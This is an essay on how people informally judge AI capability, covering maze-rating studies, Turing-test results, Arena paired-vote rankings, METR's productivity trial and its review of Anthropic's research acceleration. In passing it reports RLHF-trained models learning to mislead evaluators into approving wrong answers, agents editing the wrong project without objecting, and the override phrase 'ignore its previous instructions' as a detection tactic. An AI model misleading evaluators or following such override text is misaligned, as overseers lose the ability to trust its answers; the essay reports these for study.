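Most people form their opinions of an AI system by using it, reading some of its output, or listening to someone else who has, without ever running a benchmark. This *informal assessment* comes naturally because people judge each other in the same way.

### Judging other people

Someone who watches another person solve a problem can judge the plan or the result. A good plan usually gets a good result, but luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Outcome or Strategy?*, separated plan from result with short animated films of a mouse looking for a treat in a maze. The treat was equally likely to be in any square the mouse hadn't seen. An efficient mouse searched in an order that kept the search short on average, while a lucky one happened to head for the right place. Viewers rated each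 mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5.

In the first experiment, 12 people from a Canadian university gave efficient mice almost the same rating whether they found the treat quickly (4.7) or only after searching everywhere (4.6). A second experiment with 30 people online revealed two kinds of judge. Nineteen went mainly by the mouse's strategy, and the others by the outcome:

| What the film showed | Strategy judges | Outcome judges |
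|---|---|---|
| Good plan, treat found quickly | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Good plan, treat found late | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Lucky guess | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Good first choice, then the film stopped | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Poor first choice, then the film stopped | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Forgetful, inefficient wandering | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The outcome judges gave a lucky guess as much credit as a good plan that worked. When they couldn't see the result, they rated good and poor choices about the same.

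To test whether people's own skill affects how they judge others, Kryven (2018), in *Attributed Intelligence*, had 94 people search mazes before rating recordings of other people's searches. The better someone planned, the more their ratings favoured efficient searches over inefficient ones, with a correlation of 0.54. But those who said they judged by outcome were only slightly worse planners, choosing the best step 84% of the time, against 87% for the others. They rated efficient searches highly even when the searcher was unlucky, but mistakenly rated inefficient searches about as highly when luck made them succeed.

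In further maze experiments, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (*Plans or Outcomes*, 2021) found that the weight people put on plans and outcomes was related to their *cognitive reflection*, the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a sandwich and a coffee cost $12 together and the sandwich costs $10 more than the coffee, the coffee costs $1, not the tempting $2.

People who can't follow a plan can reasonably fall back on judging the planner by results, because good planners succeed more often. But averaging out luck takes many results, and people often form an opinion of an AI system after one impressive demonstration.

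In ordinary life, people mostly judge each other from conversation. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German study by Christoph Heine and colleagues that tested how well this works. They showed 198 people, mostly students, one-minute videos of 50 others reading a weather report aloud, explaining the word "symmetry" or doing similar tasks. The viewers rated each person's intelligence on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings with intelligence test results.

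Viewers judged intelligence more accurately if they were more intelligent, better at perceiving emotions or more satisfied with their lives. Gender, empathy, openness and social curiosity made no difference. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a post on an IQ-test forum, reports a correlation of about 0.21 between viewers' IQ and their accuracy, and no correlation above 0.23 for any trait. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the differences in accuracy, so the post's conclusion that "it takes one to know one" is too strong.

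The accurate viewers relied on how clearly people spoke and what they said, including their vocabulary. An earlier experiment, *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence*, also found that intelligence showed much more in how people sounded than in how they looked. Its judges were more accurate when they only heard a person than when they also saw them.

Clear explanations and a large vocabulary are useful cues to a person's competence because people who show them tend to do well on other mental tasks too. The same inference is much riskier with a language model, because training on an enormous amount of well-written text enables it to write fluently about subjects it handles badly.

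### The Turing test

Alan Turing's 1950 test relies on an informal judgement made in a controlled setting. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human, and then decides which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell them apart. Turing meant the test to be broad, since an interrogator can ask about almost anything.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analyses 1,023 games of this three-party version, played by 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each game lasted up to five minutes. Some models received only brief instructions and background information, while others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that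 interrogators weren't just guessing.

| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

Interrogators picked the real person in only 27% of games with GPT-4.5 using the persona, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reported an earlier online experiment in which the best version of GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games and real people passed in 66%.

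The 2025 result is good evidence that a model can pass for a person in a short chat, but the scores are a poor measure of capability. GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, although it can write programs and ELIZA does little more than follow conversational rules. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score without making it more capable.

In one Turing test study, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were about style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. Verdicts were among the most accurate when the interrogator noticed that a witness didn't know something any AI should know. A modern model therefore has to hide some of its knowledge to pass a test meant to measure intelligence.

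Better interrogators might have identified GPT-4.5 more often. The most effective strategies were saying something bizarre and telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few people tried them. In the 2023 experiment, people who knew more about language models were better at detecting them. In the 2025 experiment, neither such knowledge nor frequent chatbot use made a consistent difference. The newer models may lack the traits that helped people detect GPT-4, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

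### Rankings from paired votes

Arena, a company that runs a public ranking of AI models, asks an easier question than Turing did. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before learning the models' names. In his talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Arena's Peter Gostev reports more than 5.5 million votes on text models (Gostev, 2026).

The *Bradley–Terry model* is a standard way to turn paired votes into a ranking. It gives each system a rating R and predicts how often A will beat B:

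$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the S-shaped curve used in item response theory, with an opponent in place of a test question. The ratings are the values that make the observed votes most likely.

Suppose A's rating is 1,500 and B's is 1,460. The exponent is −0.1, so A should win about 56% of the votes between them, a modest advantage. If A won 56% of 1,000 votes, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, and the true rating gap could be anywhere from 18 to 62 points.

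More votes reduce random error, but they don't remove the bias that arises when voters prefer answers for the wrong reasons. If two models are equally accurate and users choose A's answers 55% of the time because they like its tone, A will lead by about 35 Elo points however many people vote.

Length has a similar effect. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which people tended to prefer longer answers. AI judges had a much stronger bias and almost always chose the longer answer when it was about twice as long. In another experiment, GPT-4 and an early Claude model preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words. A statistician can add length and formatting to the formula and estimate how much of a lead they explain. But this can correct too much, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it includes more of what the user needs.

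Developers can also raise their ratings by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

Even an accurate ranking shows only which answers people prefer, and the preferred answer may still be bad. Arena therefore lets users mark both answers as bad. Gostev found that in votes between the top 25 models, users rejected both answers 17–20% of the time before reasoning models appeared, about 12% after the release of o1, and about 9% most recently. On software requests from experts, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell less for medicine, finance and law.

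As with OpenAI's research tasks, users may ask for harder things as models improve, so the decline may understate progress. Gostev says, for example, that people now ask for more complex computer games than they did two years earlier.

### Judging by use

A user with a particular job in mind can try a model on it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that this works only if the user is patient. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, he recalls that GPT-5 disappointed most people when it came out. Three months later, he preferred its coding version to every other model for difficult programming.

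Goedecke thinks the usual quick checks no longer reveal much. Leading models can answer simple word puzzles, and strong models sometimes fail particular trick questions for no obvious reason. Some people ask each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Differences were easy to see when the pictures were poor, but now it is hard to say whether a pelican with its feet on the pedals is better than one whose bicycle has spokes. He is also unsure how far to trust a feeling that a model is clever, because a chatty style may make a capable model seem less capable.

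Goedecke recommends giving the model a real problem and working on the same problem oneself, because someone who hasn't done the work won't know whether the model's solution is good. This takes a lot of effort, which is wasted if the model turns out to be bad, and Goedecke had put off trying two newer models for that reason. By the time a user has a well-founded opinion of one model, its developer may have replaced it.

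Some weaknesses are obvious much sooner. Gostev was running several AI agents and sometimes sent an instruction to the wrong one, which would start changing the wrong project instead of pointing out the mistake. To see how widespread this behaviour was, he wrote roughly 155 nonsensical questions. One was how much of the variation in how often a team releases software comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names.

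The latest Claude models usually objected to the nonsensical questions, while GPT and Gemini models went along with them about half the time. More reasoning sometimes made this worse. GPT-5.4 would question the premise in one line, then spend many paragraphs trying to solve the problem anyway. Most benchmarks would miss this fault because all their questions have answers. Gostev suspects the models' training has the same gap, rewarding them heavily for solving problems but rarely for recognizing that a problem makes no sense.

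Gostev's experience is compatible with Goedecke's argument. A competent colleague would nearly always notice an instruction meant for another project, so a few failures by a model to notice one are strong evidence of a weakness. Learning how good a model is overall takes much longer, because the user has to see it succeed and fail at many kinds of work. Informal use is therefore especially good for finding out what to test.

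Long experience can also mislead people. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each task. The developers predicted that AI would reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%.

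The developers had a lot of experience with their own work but nothing to compare each task with. Someone who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long the same bug would have taken without it. The developers may also have found the work easier with AI and assumed it was faster.

The trial had few participants, used tools from early 2025, and covered projects on which the developers were already experts and had the least to gain from help. METR's later data pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because some developers had become unwilling to work without AI and either stayed out of the study or held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. The trial's finding about self-assessment matters more here than its finding about speed, because a capable tool can still slow down a particular user without that user noticing.

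### Judging something more able than yourself

In his 2008 essay *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky discusses a colleague who thought the mathematician John Conway was more intelligent than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky suggests that Conway might have had a better chance to show what he had mastered, had a talent that lay in a different direction, made better use of his youth, or simply been more intelligent. An impression formed over a short acquaintance is consistent with all of these explanations, and someone who can't keep up with Conway is badly placed to choose between them.

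When people judge how much someone knows, they are also poor at accounting for who chose the subject. In a 1977 experiment by Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz, some participants asked quiz questions on subjects they chose, and others answered them. Observers rated the questioners as more knowledgeable, even though they knew the roles had been assigned at random. People who use an AI system to learn about an unfamiliar subject are in a similar position, since they mostly see it discuss things they know little about.

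Goedecke compares judging AI to judging chess programs without ratings. An ordinary player would notice the programs improve from laughable to unbeatable. He would see no progress after that, although today's programs are far stronger than the first ones that beat him.

A small model shows how this limit works. Suppose mistakes can be obvious, moderate or subtle. A novice catches only the obvious ones, and a specialist catches everything except the subtle ones. The table gives the number of mistakes that five successive systems make in 100 answers:

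| System | Obvious | Moderate | Subtle | All mistakes | Novice sees | Specialist sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The novice sees rapid improvement up to system 3 and none afterwards. The specialist also sees system 4 improve, but can't distinguish it from system 5, which makes a third as many mistakes. Both judges think system 5 is perfect. Their impressions would be the same if progress had stopped at system 4. Once a judge can no longer find the mistakes, a feeling that AI has stopped improving is therefore no evidence that it has.

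Real judges don't have such sharp limits. They catch an occasional subtle mistake, and real systems still make some obvious ones, as Goedecke acknowledges. This helps judges only a little. If they catch 2% of subtle mistakes, they will notice 0.3 mistakes per 100 answers from system 4 and 0.1 from system 5. Even a slight preference for system 4's style would outweigh that difference, and the less accurate system would win the vote.

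Systems can also become more convincing without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied models trained on people's approval of their answers. The training made the models better at convincing evaluators, who had only a few minutes per answer, but no better at the tasks. After training, evaluators approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming. More time would probably have helped the evaluators, but few users spend more than a few minutes checking an answer.

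Checking takes longest when the answer is nearly right. Huyen points out that anyone can reject a gibberish summary of a book, but judging a coherent one may require reading the book. Experts can judge harder answers than other people can, but there are few experts at the highest level. When the mathematician Terence Tao compared working with o1 to working with a mediocre graduate student, people joked that nobody would be qualified to judge its successors.

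This limit makes Arena's falling rate of rejected answers harder to interpret. The rate would fall if models made fewer mistakes, but also if they made just as many and users noticed fewer. To separate the two explanations, Arena could have specialists carefully check a sample of the answers users preferred and see whether the share with serious mistakes has fallen as fast as the rejection rate. This would be easier in mathematics, where specialists can settle whether a proof is correct.

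## How rapid capability gain affects informal judgement

People usually form an impression of an AI system on one occasion and rely on it later. This works well enough when systems change slowly, but the impression goes out of date when they improve fast. People also get little practice at judging systems near their own level before those systems surpass them. Signs that used to indicate competence may stop doing so, and developers may already be using better models than the public has seen.

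### Why some expected people to be caught out

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people picture intelligence on too short a scale, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at the same point. An AI that moved along the longer scale at a steady speed would seem stupid for years, then pass from village idiot to Einstein so quickly that few people would notice the stages in between. The argument depends on the distances between levels of intelligence, which, as Lewis argues, current measures can't determine.

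Later that year, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how fast such progress would be. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might get far ahead of people within weeks, inside a single project. Hanson expected many small innovations that would spread between companies and keep any one project from getting far ahead. If Hanson is right, the public will see many intermediate products and can revise its opinion with each, but in Yudkowsky's scenario it may not have time to do so.

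Even people who see the evidence may not act on it. Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) discusses a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When two actors in the room ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. Yudkowsky thinks they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without embarrassment. He argues that no event would do the same for AGI. The announcements of September 2026 didn't, since people disagreed about whether to believe them.

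The essay also claims that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists in the field. A reader on the website MetaFilter objected that AI had the opposite problem, because people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. The objection is fair, because a list of technologies that arrived unexpectedly can't show how often people expected one that didn't arrive.

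### Impressions that go out of date

If the length of task that AI agents can do doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's latest estimate has it, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, in a year. The table shows how far out an old impression would be at that pace and at METR's earlier estimate of about seven months:

| Age of the impression | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
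|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times too low | 1.8 times too low |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2 years | 11 | 102 |

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon in METR's estimates, at 5.3 hours. A year later, METR put the best models at about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, the longest horizon grew by a factor of roughly 7.5, though METR used different tasks for the two estimates.

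To keep an informal estimate of the best models' time horizon within a factor of two, a person has to try a new model about as often as the horizon doubles. Goedecke needed three months to decide that GPT-5 was good. At the faster pace, the best horizon would have grown 1.8-fold in that time.

People can correct an old impression of AI for the pace of progress, but their estimate of that pace can be out of date too. On 25 February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, while noting that the trend was speeding up. In January, METR had already published much shorter doubling times for recent models. Someone who used the seven-month figure to update a year-old impression would have multiplied it by 3.3. If the true doubling time was 3.6 months, the result would still have been too low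 by a factor of three.

The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing power. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown so far.

How much the delay matters also depends on the work. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the implied horizon at 80% success hardly changed between March and October 2026, whereas at METR's pace it would have almost quadrupled. A researcher who needed agents to succeed 80% of the time could have relied in October on an impression formed in March and been nearly correct. This supports Naam's view that progress on messy work is slower.

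Regular users also have the advantage of seeing the change in small steps. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Someone who used both got new evidence quickly.

People who have stopped using AI are the most likely to have outdated views of it. Someone who was disappointed by AI in 2024 has little reason to try it again, while someone who found it useful will keep using it and notice improvements. Unfavourable impressions therefore probably go uncorrected for longer than favourable ones. A survey could check this by asking people what they think AI can do and when they last used it.

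### How long systems stay near the human level

A one-hour task is a small favour to ask of a colleague, and a 40-hour task is a week's assignment. Most people can judge work in this range because they have done such work or given it to others. Going from one-hour to 40-hour tasks takes 5.3 doublings in task length, which is 19 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months and 37 months if each takes seven. A user who needs three months to judge a model could judge about six models in a row in 19 months, or 12 in 37 months.

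This has already happened on METR's tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025, and by November 2026 the best models had reached about a working week.

The research group AI Impacts (2020) collected historical data on how long machines took to cross the range of human performance at particular tasks. Most took far longer than 21 months:

| Task | Levels | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
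| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet, a test of recognizing what is in a picture | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Yudkowsky's picture, in which AI takes a long time to reach the human range and then crosses it quickly, fits only ImageNet. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and three more to match a trained one. Go seems to show the reverse. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs reached beginner level within 19 years of the first attempt, then took more than 30 to become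 superhuman. Perhaps this is because human skill varies more at Go, where the best players have trained since childhood, than at image recognition, where nearly any adult can recognize a dog.

The number of years AI takes to cross the human range is a poor measure of how wide that range is, because it also depends on how many people worked on the problem and how fast their computers were. A slow crossing can also end abruptly. In 2014, the best Go programs still needed a head start of several stones to beat professionals. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Even a Go player with decades of practice at judging computer programs would have been surprised.

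These are also single tasks, mostly games, and the data predate today's language models. A language model can be far better than people at one kind of work and far worse at another, so there is no single date when it passes human level. METR's figure of 21 months is the more relevant of the two kinds of evidence, but it applies only to tidy technical tasks. People may have much more time to learn to judge AI at work where it improves more slowly.

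### Cues that stop going with competence

A judge who can't check an answer has to rely on signs that tend to go with right answers, such as clear writing. Suppose 80% of a system's right answers are clearly written and only 20% of its wrong ones are. Clear writing then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4. If a later system writes clearly in 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, clear writing multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The later system may be more accurate, but readers who still trust clear writing will accept almost all of its mistakes.

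People can learn new cues, but only by finding out which answers were wrong. This takes time, and the next model may make different mistakes. The Turing test experiments fit this, since knowing about language models helped people detect GPT-4 but made no consistent difference with GPT-4.5.

People also treat success at one kind of work as a sign of competence at another. A person who can finish a week-long programming project alone can usually tell whether an idea for a new test is any good. The models in METR's November update could do much of the programming, yet METR's staff found none of their designs for new evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. It is reasonable to infer a new employee's judgement from their programming skill, but a manager who did the same with these models would have overrated them. A manager who saw only the poor designs might have underrated the models'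 programming.

### Models the public hasn't used

Even someone who tries every new model on its first day sees only what developers have released. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

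METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. Its main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depends on which models it includes:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
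|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. If so, the company's recent pace overstates how much faster the world's best models are improving.

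Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be used to argue for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no other change in the rate. The newer internal models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the data quite well.

It is less clear how far the public lags behind. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models whose training ended between July and October. dprkay noticed that two of the models on the graph had the same dates as public models and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. At METR's pace, three weeks adds about 14% to the time horizon, which is trivial compared with the progress missed by someone whose impression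 is a year old. The gap would matter much more if a developer kept a model to itself for six months.

AI developers also use their models more heavily than the public does. OpenAI reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Few people outside such companies will see what a model can do on that budget.

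#### How far to trust the estimate

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think much of the acceleration probably came from investing money and other resources faster, but don't determine AI's share.

METR also says its estimate of the acceleration may be too high, because the index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It may instead be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and because the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

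Outsiders can't settle these questions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

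Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly claimed a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace. In a confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below twofold and said this was probably too high if anything, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

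The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The published measurement has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show which side of the threshold the company is on.

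### When people overrate AI

Anthropic's staff have used models that the public hasn't, so they avoid much of the delay. Their impressions may still be far too favourable. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought.

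The polls don't strictly contradict METR's estimate that progress has only doubled. If AI made half of a project's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time, a speed-up of 1.85 times. Someone thinking mainly of the faster half could honestly report a twelvefold gain.

Outsiders had made similar objections to earlier claims. The discussion around *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* compares a claimed fourfold increase in productivity with a low-confidence guess of about 1.55x. One contributor complains that very smart employees at AI companies have long felt that the next model changes everything. METR's trial is another reason for doubt, because the open-source developers in it believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

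Rapid progress can make informal judgements of AI capability too low or too high. People who rarely use AI tend to miss improvements, while enthusiastic users may assume that a large improvement in part of their work extends to all of it.

### Forecasts and tests fall behind too

Careful forecasters have also underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

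Cotra's forecast is a more demanding test because she follows the subject professionally and was forecasting only months ahead. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below roughly 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative". By November, METR's estimate was about a working week, near the top of her range.

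Forecasts seem to have been too low mainly for benchmark results and too high for messy work. If Naam is right, the *AI 2027* forecast for real tasks was far too high.

Formal tests also become outdated quickly. The best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems when the tier came out in July 2025, and the tier was saturated 14 months later. Corrections to faulty problems account for part of the rise. Results can come late or not at all. METR warns that it may take some time to test a new model or may skip it entirely, and its public tracker covers only released models.

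How long a test stays useful depends on how far its hardest tasks are beyond the best current system. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about a hundredfold in two years. To last that long, a test made when the best horizon is 40 hours would need tasks that take people 4,000 hours, or about two working years. Timing someone on one of these tasks would take as long as the test was supposed to last. It is therefore hard for METR to avoid using estimated task lengths, even though they make the results less certain.

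When a formal test gets too easy, everyone can see from scores close to 100% that it no longer separates the best systems. An informal judge who can no longer find mistakes gets no such warning, and may conclude that progress has stopped.

### Remedies

Each of the following remedies addresses a different cause of error:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks, repeated on each release | Out-of-date impressions | Mistakes the user can't recognize |
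| Blind comparison | Expectations about a new or famous model | A preference for long or polished answers |
| Predictions written down beforehand | A tendency to guess too low or too high | Faults in the measure used to check them |
| Evaluators with inside access | Ignorance of unreleased models | Outsiders' inability to check the evaluators |

A user could make a private test from 20 tasks they have already done at work, and give each new model the same instructions. Some should be tasks that current models fail, so that improvement is visible. A test this small shows only large changes, and a rise from 10 tasks solved to 13 could easily be luck, because the same model may solve different tasks on a second attempt. The tasks also stop being fully private once the user sends them to a developer, unless the developer agrees not to train on them.

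Blind comparison prevents users from rating an answer highly just because it came from the newest model. It would be most useful to people who have just read an enthusiastic announcement. They also need to check the answers to find out whether the model is better or only more pleasant to read.

Predictions need numbers so that people can check them against results. Cotra could tell within weeks that her forecast was too low because she had written down a median and a range. If she had predicted only "rapid progress", almost any result would have seemed to confirm it. One forecast can't reveal a consistent bias, but someone who made ten forecasts and saw nine results exceed the predicted medians would have good reason to raise the next forecast.

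Of these remedies, only inside access covers unreleased models, and it can also expose weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and thereby causing a catastrophe. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR found provided little evidence because of its small sample, Anthropic's framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

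For the November report, METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word. Anthropic could make the findings easier to trust, without publishing the evidence, by letting a second group examine the same material and make its own estimate before seeing METR's.
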